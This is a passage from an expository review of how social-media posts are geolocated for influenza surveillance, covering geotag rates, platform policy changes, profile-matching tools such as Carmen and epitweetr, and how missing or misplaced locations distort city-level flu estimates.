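The study's abstract attributes 17.13% to profile matching, but the table shows that profiles alone provided 14.92%. Geotags added only 2.2 percentage points because many people who geotagged had also named their state.

The strict matching rule would have missed a profile that said only "Chicago". Huang and Carley instead looked up profile text in a worldwide database of place names. They recognized a location in 41.2% of profiles, while 38.6% were empty and the rest contained text such as "in your heart".

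Recognizing more profile locations may reduce accuracy. In 37,101 comparisons by Burton and colleagues, the state in the profile matched the state in the geotag 87.69% of the time. Huang and Carley measured the distance from each user's profile location to that user's nearest geotag, which was within 10 miles for 38.93% of users and within 100 miles for 58.86%. The two results are not directly comparable because Burton and colleagues covered the United States, while Huang and Carley covered the world. A profile that names only a country may also be mapped to a single point hundreds of miles from the user's home.

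Both tests cover only people who geotag, and Burton and colleagues note that these people may be more truthful in their profiles than others. In Huang and Carley's data, 33% of users with a recognizable profile location had geotagged, compared with 16% of users who left the field empty, so profiles and geotags tend to locate the same people. Geotaggers are also more likely to have followers who geotag, which makes it harder for programs to locate the remaining users through their contacts.

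### Who shares a location

Sloan and Morgan identified users' sex from their first names and found that 4.2% of men and 4.1% of women had geotagged. The rate was lower, at 2.4%, among the 60% of users without a recognizable name. Some of these users were probably businesses and other organizations, and others may have wanted more privacy.

Users who geotagged their posts were slightly older, with a mean age of 21.6 compared with 20.8 for other users. But the researchers could find an age for only 0.2% of users, mostly young people who gave it in an English-language profile. The data are therefore almost no help in judging whether older people share their location, which would matter for a disease that affects age groups differently.

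The researchers used a program to find job titles in the profiles of users with a UK time zone. The share who geotagged their posts ranged from 3.3% of people in routine jobs to 4.2% of small employers and people in semi-routine jobs. The program sometimes mistook a hobby such as photography for a job, so a gap of less than one percentage point is weak evidence that occupational classes differ.

Language made a much bigger difference. The table groups users by the language of their tweets. The first two columns of percentages come from Sloan and Morgan and the last from Huang and Carley, who saw many more tweets per user.

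| Language | Setting on | Geotagged in 1% sample | Geotagged in longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 28.9% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| Japanese | 30.2% | 0.8% | 9.8% |
| Arabic | 29.5% | 0.9% | 12.9% |
| English | 44.1% | 3.3% | 30.2% |
| Turkish | 46.0% | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| Portuguese | 58.5% | 5.9% | 35.9% |
| Indonesian | 55.8% | 7.0% | 42.5% |

Groups that are more likely to have the setting on do not always geotag more. Among people who tweeted in Russian, 18.2% had it on, a smaller share than among Korean speakers, but 2.0% geotagged, about five times the Korean share.

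These differences would badly distort a map of raw counts. In Huang and Carley's collection, 4.6% of Turkish tweets had a geotag, compared with 0.14% of Korean ones. If people wrote equal numbers of flu tweets in both languages and geotagged at these rates, the map would show about 33 Turkish tweets for every Korean one. Huang and Carley suggest giving more weight to tweets in languages whose speakers rarely geotag. Dividing the number of geotagged flu posts by the number of all geotagged posts in the same language would also help, but estimates for Korean speakers would still depend on very few posts.

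The same problem can arise within a city where people speak several languages. A change in the mix of languages on the platform could alter the number of posts that can be placed on a map even if the number of sick people stayed the same.

### Matching state populations does not make users typical

Burton and colleagues report a more encouraging result from comparing the number of located users in each US state with the 2010 census. The correlation with population was 0.97 for users with exact coordinates, 0.97 for those with place tags and 0.98 for those located from their profiles. They saw no sign that people in some states were disproportionately likely to share a location.

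A correlation this high is easy to get because states differ so much in population. Suppose three states have 30 million, 10 million and 2 million people, and a researcher locates 30,000, 10,000 and 4,000 users in them. The smallest state has twice as many located users per person as either of the others, yet the correlation between population and located users is 0.998. In the real data, the District of Columbia had an unusually high number of Twitter users per resident, probably because many people who tweet from there or give Washington as their location live in the surrounding suburbs.

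Even if the number of located users in each state were perfectly proportional to its population, those users might not be typical of the state. If a researcher located one person in every 1,000 in each state, and all of them were students, the correlation with population would be 1, but the sample would contain no young children or retired people. Comparing state totals shows roughly where located users are, but judging whether they resemble their neighbours requires information on age, sex, income and health. Burton and colleagues also say that much more information is needed on characteristics such as ethnicity, age and sex.

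### How geotagged flu tweets differ from the rest

*Understanding the spatio-temporal characteristics of Twitter data with geotagged and non-geotagged content* (Issa, Tsou and colleagues, 2017) compared tweets containing "flu" from within 17 miles of the centres of four US cities, collected from 23 January to 17 May 2014.

| City | Flu tweets | Geotagged | Retweets among geotagged tweets | Retweets among other tweets |
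|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 58,239 | 1% | 0.35% | 60.01% |
| New York | 28,356 | 4% | 0.21% | 23.98% |
| San Diego | 3,115 | 8% | 1.37% | 26.51% |
| Denver | 2,608 | 6% | 2.7% | 33.35% |

The few geotagged retweets are possible because Twitter treats a message that someone copies and pastes by hand as a new tweet.

Los Angeles had the lowest share of geotagged tweets largely because the singer Demi Lovato's posts about being ill produced about 28,000 retweets on three days, nearly half of the city's flu tweets for the whole period. Removing retweets and tweets with links from the non-geotagged group cut that group from 57,497 tweets to 5,190. The 742 geotagged tweets then made up about 13% of the total instead of 1%, without any new information about location. In Denver, the same step raised the share from 6% to about 14%. A published share of geotagged tweets therefore means little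 unless the researchers say whether they counted retweets.

Filtering also made the numbers of geotagged and other flu tweets rise and fall more closely together. In Denver, the correlation between them increased from 0.03 to 0.47. That is still moderate, but Denver had only about ten geotagged tweets a week (158 in 16 weeks), and counts that small vary a lot by chance.

Of the geotagged flu tweets, 49% came from residential land, compared with 30% of geotagged tweets about the film *Ted*. Issa and colleagues suggest that people tweet from home when they are ill. This fits with some of the flu tweets being infection posts, although the researchers did not separate those from awareness posts.

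Geotagged tweets on all subjects include many automated posts. Tsou classed 29% of them in San Diego and 53% in Columbus, Ohio, as noise from spam and automated or partly automated accounts. Tasse and colleagues found that many accounts posting from a single spot only advertised jobs. Job advertisements rarely mention flu, so they would barely affect the number of infection posts. But they would add to the total number of geotagged posts, so a burst of hiring could lower the share of posts about infection and look like a fall in illness.

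### Twitter's changes in 2015 and 2019

Sloan and Morgan collected their data in April 2015, the month Twitter made its first big change to geotagging. Its app had attached exact coordinates by default when a user added a location, but the change made a place tag the default. *The Effect of Twitter App Policy Changes* (2022) compared the months before and after the change in part of London, among users who had shared coordinates in both periods. The share of their geotagged tweets with exact coordinates fell from 97.3% to 17.5%.

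Tweets with coordinates in that area dropped from about 6,000 a day to 1,000, while tweets with a city tag rose from almost none to about 400, so the total number of geotagged tweets fell by roughly three-quarters. A researcher counting geotagged flu tweets through the spring of 2015 would have seen a sudden drop unrelated to flu.

On 18 June 2019, Twitter announced it was removing precise geotagging because most people did not use it. Three days later, it clarified that users could still tag a general place. The University at Buffalo's *New paper on the removal of precise geotagging in tweets* (2020) lists three remaining options: tagging a place, adding precise coordinates to a photo, and posting through another app such as Instagram. In the London data, the share of tweets with exact coordinates fell by about another half.

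According to the University at Buffalo's *Expert*, Yingjie Hu and Ruo-Qian Wang concluded in a 2020 commentary that the effect on research might not be pivotal, because a large proportion of the precise geotags in three collections of tweets came from other apps. The tweets were about extreme weather, so the proportion could differ for posts about illness.

Kruspe, Rode-Hasinger and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Twitter geolocations*, largely support that conclusion for health research. They found no similar decline in place tags after 2019, and they note that health studies using coordinates usually converted them to a city or larger area anyway. In Huang and Carley's data, 83% of tweets with only a place tag named a city. The change matters more for studies within cities, such as the comparison of homes and shopping areas by Issa and colleagues.

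But Kruspe and colleagues also show that coordinates were never as reliable as many researchers assumed. When someone shared an Instagram post on Twitter, the coordinates marked a place the user had picked from a list, which could be anywhere in the world, so a user at home in Leeds could tag a beach in Spain. They concluded that, by 2021, researchers should no longer assume that coordinates showed where someone was when posting. Place tags added in Twitter's own app were more reliable, because the app offered only places within roughly 200 metres of the device.

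It is unclear how common geotags were by 2021. Kruspe and colleagues put the share of tweets with any geotag at 0.06% in one part of their study and at 1–2% in another. A city could have enough posts to use at the higher share but too few at the lower one. X has since banned coordinates in posts from outside programs, which appears to have also stopped geotagged posts from arriving through Instagram.

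### Country labels on X and Weibo

X began to show account locations on 21 November 2025, in a profile section called "About this account". The label gives a country by default, or a wider region if the user prefers. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) found no apparent way to hide it altogether. X infers the location from the IP addresses an account uses, so the label does not depend on what the user writes.

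An account's country label could help with national estimates. It gives researchers a way to notice when a profile says "Texas" but its owner posts from Nigeria. The label does not identify a user's state or city, and because it applies to the whole account, it does not show where someone wrote a particular post.

The label can also be wrong. According to X's own disclaimer, quoted by Axios (2025), "recent travel or temporary relocation" can affect it. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another place, can also make the label show the wrong country. X's head of product promised an update that would make the labels about 99% accurate, according to Outlook Business' *X Rolls Out 'About this account' Feature*.

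In *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) studied 8,200 accounts that mentioned US politics and claimed a US location. They chose equal numbers of accounts whose claim matched X's location label and accounts whose claim contradicted it, so the study doesn't show how often profiles or labels are wrong. Some of the mismatched accounts may also belong to people who had moved abroad without updating their profile.

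The label led some people to post less. Over the next 14 weeks, the mismatched accounts posted 13.1% less than they would have if they had followed the same trend as the others. The fall was 29.2% for accounts that the label placed in Africa and 24.4% for those it placed in Asia. These were politically engaged accounts, so the figures may not apply to users in general. But if there were many similar accounts, a US post count that relied on profiles would have fallen in late 2025 even if Americans posted as much as before.

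Weibo reveals more about users' locations than X does. Like other Chinese platforms, it must display a location based on the user's internet address, which appears next to posts as well as on profiles. For users in China, the label names a province. That would be precise enough for an estimate covering a whole province, such as Guangdong, but not a single city. VPNs and travel can also make the label wrong.

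As of 2025, Bluesky, Mastodon and Reddit had no standard way to geotag a post, although any of them may have added one since. Researchers had to infer locations from what people wrote in their posts or profiles, or from Reddit forums devoted to a particular city. A post in a city's forum is a weak clue to where its author lives, because tourists and people planning to move to the city also post there.

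## How accurately a missing location can be inferred

When a post has no geotag, a program can estimate its location from the author's profile, words or online contacts. These methods usually estimate where the author lives, which may not be where they wrote the post. Ajao, Hong and Liu (2015), in *A survey of location inference techniques on Twitter*, note that the first studies did not distinguish between the two. A post can also mention somewhere else, and at least one health agency's tool tries to identify that place instead.

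### Matching profile text to a list of places

Profile matching is the simplest method. Dredze, Paul and colleagues (2013), in *Carmen*, describe a program of that name which they built for public health research. It handles each tweet as follows:

- If the tweet has a place tag, Carmen looks up the tagged city, state and country in its own list of places.
- If the tweet has only coordinates, Carmen picks a listed place within 25 miles.
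- Otherwise, Carmen takes the text in the profile's location field, removes the punctuation, ignores capitals and looks for the result among the names on its list.
- Carmen also checks whether the text after a comma names a country or a US state, so an unfamiliar town followed by "Ohio" still gives a state.

Most of the work on Carmen went into its list of places. The researchers started with common profile entries from several million tweets, deleted invalid ones such as "Neverland", and merged different names for the same place, such as "NYC" and "New York City". This left 4,811 places. They then used a program to find nicknames. People whose profiles said "bmore" often exchanged messages with people whose profiles said "Baltimore", so the program treated both as names for the same city. Carmen doesn't analyze the text of tweets, which helps it process about 27,000 of them a second.

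Commercial map services can also turn profile text into a location. *Where in the World are You?* (2013) tested Yahoo's and Google's services on 1,000 users from each of several study areas. Each service placed about 45% of users correctly, counting blank profiles as failures. The paper suggests that such services could do little better on their own.

A program can correctly identify the place named in a user's profile and still get the user's location wrong. *Where on Earth Do Users Say They Are?* (2024) treats these as separate tasks, identifying the named place and locating the user. If someone in Leeds writes "Paris" in their profile, linking the entry to the French capital may be the correct reading of the text, but it puts the user in the wrong country.

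### Predicting location from words

People often mention local sports teams and landmarks or use regional dialect. A program can learn how common each word is in each place from users whose location it already knows. One standard method, naive Bayes, then scores every possible place for a new user:

score(place) = P(place) × P(word 1 | place) × P(word 2 | place) × …

P(place) is the share of all users who live there, and P(word | place) is the probability that someone there uses the word. The program chooses the place with the highest score.

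Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 users in a city and 10,000 in a nearby town. One in 100 users in the town uses a certain word, and one in 1,000 in the city does. The word is ten times as common in the town, but 1,000 of the people who use it live in the city and only 100 in the town. A program with no other information about these people will place them all in the city. It will be right about 91% of them and wrong about all 100 in the town. More local words could correct this, but many people don't write enough of them.

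### Using the locations of online contacts

People communicate more with others in the same city, so a user's contacts are a clue to where the user lives. Ajao and colleagues describe a system that starts with users who geotag. It places each of them at the geometric median of their last five geotagged tweets within a 15 km radius. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the others:

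m = argmin Σ distance(x, y)

Here x is a candidate location, and the sum covers every known location y. The system then uses these people to infer the locations of others in their network.

The geometric median also works well for contacts' locations because a few distant contacts barely affect it. If three of someone's five contacts live in Leeds, one in London and one in Sydney, the median is Leeds. Averaging the latitudes and longitudes would put the person in the Mediterranean, south of Turkey.

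Inferring a person's location from their friends' locations requires data on who is connected to whom, and it works poorly for well-known people, whose followers may live anywhere. Errors can also spread, because a program that puts one person in the wrong city may then use that location to infer where their friends live.

### Why locating more posts means more errors

Researchers mainly judge these programs by the share of posts or users they locate, the share of those they locate correctly, and the median error. A location counts as correct if it matches the true one at a given level, such as the country, or falls within a given distance of it. The median error is the distance in kilometres that half of the errors fall below.

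*Twitter climate discourse as a signal of pro-environmental behaviors* (2026) uses 15.8 million tweets, more than a third of which have a location, mostly from profiles. For tweets that also had coordinates, the median distance between the two locations was 24 km, compared with 11 and 13 km in two earlier studies. A median of 24 km may be good enough for a large region, but it doesn't show how large the errors are in the worst half of the locations.

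The choice of accuracy measure can change which method looks best. In *How Well Did You Locate Me?*, Mourad, Scholer and colleagues compared fifteen methods of locating Twitter users and found that this choice could substantially affect an experiment's conclusions. They recommend reporting several measures.

A program can usually locate more posts by accepting weaker evidence, but it then makes more errors. Dredze and colleagues tested Carmen's profile matching on 56,167 geotagged tweets, with and without the nicknames their program had found. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

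| | Hand-checked names | Nicknames added |
|---|---|---|
| Located share | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| Right country, among located tweets | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Right country, per 1,000 tweets | 357 | 403 |
| Wrong country, per 1,000 tweets | 28 | 41 |

Adding the nicknames located another 59 tweets per 1,000, a net gain of 46 correct countries and 13 wrong ones. About 78% of the additional locations were therefore right, well below the 92.7% for the hand-checked list. The overall share correct fell by two percentage points because most of the tweets were easy to locate with either list.

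Researchers can also improve accuracy by accepting fewer locations. *Regional and temporal patterns of partisan polarization during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes a study that accepted a profile location only if two map services returned coordinates within one degree of each other. This removes many doubtful matches, but one degree of latitude is about 111 km, so the two services could still place the location in different cities.

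### Carmen's accuracy in influenza studies

Carmen located 22.3% of the 43.7 million tweets in a 1% sample from March 2013. About 96% of these locations came from profiles. Carmen identified a city for 63% of the tweets it located and only a country for 23%.

In the 2012–13 influenza study by Broniatowski and colleagues, Carmen likewise located 22% of the tweets. They report that it was right for 92% of US cases but only 61% of New York City cases, even though they counted any location within 50 miles of the city as correct. If the same error rate applied to the 4,800 infection tweets that Carmen assigned to New York, almost 1,900 of them would have come from more than 50 miles away.

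The difference between 92% and 61% is partly due to geographic scale. If someone moves from New York to Chicago without updating their profile, Carmen still puts them in the right country but the wrong city. In the general test of profile matching, Carmen likewise found the right country for more than 90% of located tweets but came within 25 miles for only about 55%.

Separating tweets by country can be very useful when the countries' epidemics follow different courses. Dredze and colleagues found that during the 2009 pandemic, tweets from all countries had a correlation of 0.51 with UK flu figures. Using only the tweets that Carmen placed in the UK raised this to 0.88, while US tweets had a correlation of 0.20. In the mild 2011–12 season, however, UK tweets had a lower correlation with the UK figures (0.51) than US tweets did (0.63). The researchers suggest that a larger number of tweets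 from the wrong country may have been more useful than a small number from the right one.

### How location tools age

The original Carmen relied on places that were common in mostly English tweets from 2009 to 2012. *Changes in Tweet Geolocation over Time* (Zhang, DeLucia and Dredze, 2022) introduced Carmen 2.0, which uses the worldwide place database GeoNames. The old list had grown to 7,041 places by then, and the new one had 73,921.

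Both lists were tested on 15.3 million place-tagged tweets from 2013 to 2021. The new list raised the share of non-US tweets that could be located from 33% to 43%, but both lists located about 51% of US tweets. Among located tweets whose tag gave a city, Carmen named the right city for about 54% in the United States and 11–19% elsewhere.

Carmen named the right country for more than 98%, but this does not show that it had become more accurate since 2013. The earlier test compared profiles with geotags. In the newer test, Carmen appears to have had access to the same place tags that the researchers used as the correct answers.

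The share of tweets that were located fell over time with every list, from 80–90% for tweets from 2013 and 2014 to 40–50% for 2015 and below 20% after 2018. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the decline in coordinates and place tags on Twitter. That can't be the whole explanation, because every tweet in the test had a place tag.

Profile matching may have held up better. About 60% of tweets in a separate random sample came from users who had filled in the location field, and this share stayed steady from 2013 to 2021. Carmen 2.0 located 21% of that sample, close to the original program's 22% in 2013. But the new program could match tweets to far more places, and an average over nine years could hide a decline.

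Programs that infer location from words or contacts also need new data as a platform's mix of users changes. Among tweets that Carmen 2.0 could locate, Indonesia's share fell from 11% in 2013 to less than 5% after 2015, while India's grew from very little to about 9%. A program still using the 2013 shares for P(place) would put too many people in Indonesia and too few in India.

### Epitweetr looks for the place a post mentions

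The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control developed epitweetr to issue alerts about possible health threats. Its alerts use the place a tweet is about, not the author's location. If someone who lives in Madrid tweets about Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, epitweetr should assign the tweet to that country, while a program that looks for the author's home should assign it to Madrid.

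Epitweetr first looks for words that could be place names. It then compares them with GeoNames, scores the possible matches, and accepts the best one if its score is above a threshold. In *Epitweetr*, Espinosa, Wijermans and colleagues (2022) checked the results for 1,200 tweets from four days in September 2020. Two experts each read half of the tweets and noted the best-fitting location for each one. Epitweetr found the right country for 361 tweets (30.1%) and the right location below country level for 311 (25.9%).

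These percentages would be higher under the usual definition of share correct. The study's printed formula divides by all 1,200 tweets, but the experts found a location in only 66.6% of them, or about 800. A program that found every location correctly would therefore have scored only 66.6%. Epitweetr assigned a location to 774 tweets and got the country right for 47% of them. The experts could not identify a location in about 190 of the 774.

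Many of the errors involved familiar names. Epitweetr did not connect the US president with the United States in 281 tweets, and correcting this would have raised country accuracy to 38.5%. Correcting for the well-known places it missed, such as countries and capitals, would have raised accuracy to 52.4%, or about 79% of the tweets that contained a location.

The 52.4% is an estimate of what a repaired version could have achieved on the same tweets, because the researchers corrected the errors after finding them. Mentions of the president may also have had an unusually large effect, since the test took place less than two months before a US presidential election.

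Epitweetr's 30.1% can't be compared directly with Carmen's 92%. Carmen's figure covers only the tweets that Carmen could locate and is based on checking profiles against geotags, while Epitweetr's covers all tweets and is based on checking the location it chose against a person's reading of the text.

### Errors that favour some places and people

Johnson and colleagues (2017) found that location programs favour large cities over rural areas. As the example of the invented city and town shows, this can happen when a program is designed to be right as often as possible, because it will choose the place with more users when the evidence is weak.

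A tool's place list can also limit how precisely it locates users. Zhang and colleagues left cities with 15,000 people or fewer out of Carmen 2.0's list, partly to protect users' privacy and partly because most tweets come from larger places. The tool may still find the right county or state for someone in a small town, but it can't name the town.

Ambiguous names are another source of error. "Washington" can mean a state, a city on the other side of the country, or a person. Many programs choose the largest place with a matching name, which is usually correct but would place someone from Paris, Texas, in France. Some profiles also name several places. In *Where in the World are You?*, 4.2% of profiles named the study area and at least one other place.

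Even a clear profile location can be out of date, and *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) warns that it may not show where an event took place. Someone who catches flu on holiday and posts about it there will add to the count for their home city.

Most accuracy tests, like the profile checks described earlier, include only people who geotag. Carmen's results suggest that these people are unusually easy to locate. Profile matching located 44.5% of tweets in the geotagged test set, but only about 21% in the general sample from March 2013. If geotaggers' profiles are also more truthful, Carmen's 92% accuracy figure is too high for everyone else.

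X's country labels allow a rough check of profile locations that does not depend on geotags. Chuai and colleagues compared the two for 47,912 accounts that had received replies from politically engaged users, and found that they agreed for 94%. This is encouraging for national counts, but these accounts may not be typical. Some of the profile locations that disagreed with the labels may also have been correct, since X's labels are not always right.

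### Language models and recent results

Recent studies use large language models to interpret profile text that a fixed list might miss. In *Beyond the "Truth"* (2026), researchers used GPT-4o mini to turn misspellings, nicknames and city names into US states for users of Truth Social, a small American platform. They matched 33.6% of the 190,445 users to a state. Account details such as the profile location were enough for 27.8%, and friends' locations added 4.4%. After checking samples by hand, they gave account details a confidence score of 1.0 and friends' locations 0.1.

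*Not in My Backyard* (2025) located many more people, assigning about 80% of its X users to a place by trying profiles first, then posts, then friends. It treated accounts with more than 1,000 followers separately because these have a national audience. The 80% includes every user who was given a location, whether or not it was correct. The Truth Social scores suggest that locations based on friends are much less reliable than those from profiles.

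Language models can also choose among places with similar names. *RACCOON* (2025) describes a system that gives a model possible matches from GeoNames and asks it to locate places mentioned in news articles. The system was very accurate overall, but its developers name two major shortcomings: it missed some places, and its results were biased by population. *A Hybrid Approach for Geo-Referencing Tweets* (Edwards, Corcoran and Jones, 2025) also combines a language model with a place list.

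No study appears to have measured how a language model's errors in locating posts from their text vary with the size of the place. The closest evidence comes from models that guess where a photograph was taken. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested four of them and found that accuracy in naming the city was 12.4% to 17.1% lower for less populous cities. These error rates don't apply to posts, because the models had visual clues that a short post about flu would lack, but the results show that newer models can also be more accurate for large cities.

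More detailed results are available for a program that is not a large language model. In *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)*, Hemmatian, Hadjarab and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate where Reddit users live from their words, the forums they use and the times they post. They trained the program on people who had mentioned where they lived. It first classifies a user as inside or outside the United States, then assigns a state or one of four regions elsewhere. If no state or region is clearly the most likely, it keeps the broader label.

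The researchers tested it on 11,875 other users, then repeated the test after removing the names of cities, states and countries from those users' posts. The F1 scores in the table give every area equal weight, regardless of how many users it has.

| Task and measure | Full text | Place names removed |
|---|---|---|
| United States or elsewhere, F1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Region outside the United States, F1 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
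| US state, F1 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| US state, share correct | 75.4% | 47.6% |
| US state, median error | 0 km | 211 km |

Removing place names had little effect on accuracy for the broad choices but greatly reduced it for states. The second column probably better reflects accuracy for people who never mention where they live. In both tests, F1 for states is lower than the share correct, which suggests the program did worse for states with fewer users.

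Hemmatian and colleagues measured error as the distance between the centres of the predicted and correct states, so a median error of 0 km does not mean that the program found people's homes. Any correct state counts as zero, even if the user lives hundreds of kilometres from its centre. Some of the state labels used for training were also wrong. Of the 51 that the researchers checked, 46 were right.

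The researchers applied the program cautiously to all 30 million authors in their collection. It gave most of them some location label but assigned only about 5% to a specific US state, and it did not try to identify cities or counties.

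## What missing and wrong locations do to city and county estimates

Suppose people in one city write 100 infection posts a week, and a health department wants to use them to estimate local flu levels. The estimate depends on how many of those posts researchers can place in the city, how many posts from elsewhere they place there by mistake, and how closely the people posting resemble their neighbours. The numbers in the first three parts below are invented to show how large each effect can be.

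### Too few located posts

The number of posts varies by chance from week to week, even when the amount of illness does not. If people post independently of one another, the typical random error in a count of n posts is 1/√n of the count. For a city with 100 posts, that is 10% if every post can be located. If a program locates 22% of posts, as Carmen did, the count falls to 22 and the error rises to about 21%. If only the 2% of posts with geotags can be located, the count falls to two and the error rises to about 71%.

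With an average of two posts a week, about one week in seven would have none. If the number of ill people doubled, the average would rise to four, but there would be a 27% chance that the next week's count stayed the same or fell. If the average rose from 22 to 44, that chance would be below 1%. Adding several weeks together reduces the error but delays the estimate. At two posts a week, it would take almost a year to collect 100.

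Random error also limits how well a local count can correlate with official figures:

highest expected r = √(c²n / (c²n + 1))

In the formula, n is the average number of located posts per week, and c is the standard deviation of the true illness rate over the season divided by its mean. The formula assumes that posts follow illness perfectly except for random variation and that the official figures contain no errors. The table uses c = 0.5.

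| Located posts per week | Random error | Highest expected r |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.98 |
| 22 | 21% | 0.92 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 2 | 71% | 0.58 |

A season with a sharper peak has a larger c and a higher limit. With c = 1, for example, the limit for four posts a week is 0.89.

### Posts placed in the wrong city

Two cities might have equal numbers of posts, with 4 infection posts per 10,000 in the first and 2 in the second. If a program assigns 20% of each city's posts to the other, the first appears to have 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 2 = 3.6 per 10,000, and the second 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4. The difference shrinks by 40%, from 2 to 1.2. In general, if the program assigns a share m of each city's posts to the other, the difference shrinks by a fraction 2m of its original size.

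Wrongly located posts distort estimates more for small places with large neighbours. Suppose a city produces 1,000,000 posts a week at a rate of 4, and a nearby town produces 100,000 at a rate of 2. If 5% of each place's posts are assigned to the other, the town gains 50,000 posts from the city and loses 5,000 of its own. The town's rate then appears to be 2.7, about a third too high, while the city's barely changes. An outbreak confined to the city would also look like a smaller outbreak in the town.

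Collecting more posts doesn't help, because a larger collection with the same errors gives the same wrong rates. Researchers who knew the error rate in each direction could work backwards to the true values. But accuracy tests usually give one overall figure, not how often a program confuses each pair of places. The correction would also enlarge the random error, because it stretches the remaining difference of 1.2 back to 2.

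### More posts do not make users typical

Suppose students make up 20% of a city's population and 60% of its social-media users. In one week, 8% of students and 3% of everyone else are ill. The true rate is 4%, but the rate among users is 6%. A random sample of 1,000 users would give an estimate of about 6%, with a typical random error of 0.75 percentage points. Increasing the sample to 100,000 would cut the random error to 0.075 points, but the estimate would still be about 2 points too high.

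Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, explain a formula by Meng that separates the parts of such an error:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The first term, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and having the condition. The term f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the condition in the population. If the city has a million people and the sample has 100,000, f is 0.1 and the square root is 3. For a condition that affects 4% of people, σ is about 0.196. A correlation of only 0.034 is therefore enough to cause an error of 2 percentage points, and a correlation that small would be hard to notice in any other way.

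A random sample of about 96 residents would have the same typical error as those 100,000 users. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) discusses this kind of equivalent sample size and warns that even a small correlation can reduce it severely when the population is large.

During the pandemic, Facebook invited a random sample of its users each day to take a health survey, which collected about 250,000 US responses a week. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that by May 2021 the survey overestimated COVID-19 vaccine uptake by 17 percentage points. It also showed that a survey of that size could be only as accurate as a random sample of 10 people.

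Reinhart and Tibshirani, who helped run the survey, agreed that it overestimated uptake but said they had designed it to detect changes and compare places. In late March 2021, when vaccination rates still differed little between states, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as well as the survey did. By early May, the rank correlation between the survey's state estimates and the official figures had reached 0.8. The survey's errors were similar enough across states for it to be useful for ranking them.

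As with ill users who don't post, a bias does the least harm when it is constant, because the fitted line corrects for it. If users always have 1.5 times the city's true illness rate, the line reduces their 6% to 4%. Suppose influenza then moves from students to other residents, who post less, so that both groups have a rate of 4%. The city's true rate is still 4%, but the rate among users has also fallen to 4%, which the fitted line reduces to 2.7%, so the outbreak appears to have shrunk.

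Correcting for a local bias also requires local official figures. A line fitted to national data would give the wrong level of illness in a university town whose users differ from those elsewhere. Posts are probably harder to correct than responses to the Facebook survey, whose organizers at least chose whom to invite, because a post count includes only people who decide to write about being ill.

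### Eleven cities and two kinds of health data

Aslam and colleagues compared weekly counts of flu tweets in 11 cities with each city's official figures for the 2013–14 season. Twitter's search tool located each tweet by its coordinates if the user shared them, and otherwise by the home town in the user's profile. The official figures came from sentinel doctors, who volunteer to report the share of their patients with flu-like illness, and from hospital emergency departments, which often have to report it.

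The table shows how many tweets the classifier accepted as coming from people who were probably ill, and how the weekly counts of those tweets correlated with each official series.

| City | Accepted tweets | r with sentinel doctors | r with emergency departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 12,632 | 0.55 | No data |
| Chicago | 5,116 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Boston | 3,813 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Seattle | 2,941 | No data | 0.82 |
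| Detroit | 2,195 | 0.76 | No data |
| Denver | 1,942 | 0.69 | No data |
| San Diego | 1,808 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Nashville | 1,630 | 0.83 | No data |
| Cleveland | 1,497 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Fort Worth | 1,236 | 0.85 | No data |
| Columbus | 1,034 | −0.24 | 0.87 |

Small counts can't explain the weak results here. Even Columbus, which had the fewest accepted tweets, had about 38 a week, enough for a correlation of up to 0.95 under the assumptions in the first table. New York had ten times as many tweets as Fort Worth and a much lower correlation.

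In Columbus, tweets from nearly the same weeks had a correlation of −0.24 with figures from sentinel providers and 0.87 with another official series. Aslam and colleagues report that generally no more than two sentinel providers sent in figures each week, for a city of more than 800,000 people. A researcher with only the sentinel figures would have concluded that tweets were useless in Columbus, though the problem was probably in the health data.

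Tweets that the filter accepted matched emergency visits better than the full set of flu tweets did in each of the six cities with emergency data. In Boston, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.61. San Diego's correlation of 0.93 with laboratory-confirmed cases is the highest in the study, but that comparison covers one city and one season, and Aslam and colleagues call it a small pilot.

Allen, Tsou and colleagues (2016), in *Applying GIS and Machine Learning Methods to Twitter Data for Multiscale Surveillance*, extended the work to more cities. Their abstract mentions 30, but their results cover 31. The two teams shared members and studied the same season, so this study does not independently confirm the earlier work. Allen and colleagues set a different search radius for each city, added the keyword "influenza", and removed retweets and tweets with links before applying their classifier.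 They don't report the number of tweets per city.

Correlations with sentinel figures again ranged widely, from −0.235 in Columbus to 0.855 in Fort Worth. Correlations with emergency figures were all high, from 0.784 in Cleveland to 0.916 in San Diego, but hospitals had not reported for every week, and Boston's 0.804 is based on only nine weeks. In Cleveland, the sentinel figure often dropped abruptly to 0.0%, which suggests missing reports.

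San Diego's correlation with sentinel figures was 0.88 in the first study and 0.693 in the second, even though both used the same kind of official data. The difference could come from the search area, the filters or the weeks included.

In Baltimore, the correlation with CDC's figures for the surrounding region was only 0.031. The researchers read the tweets and found many about "fresher's flu", a term for the illnesses that spread at the start of a university year. After they adjusted the filter, Baltimore's results resembled those of other cities. The phrase is mainly British, so some of those tweets may have come from abroad. Allen and colleagues treat them as a language problem and don't discuss that possibility.

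### Small counts in New York, Cincinnati and Cook County

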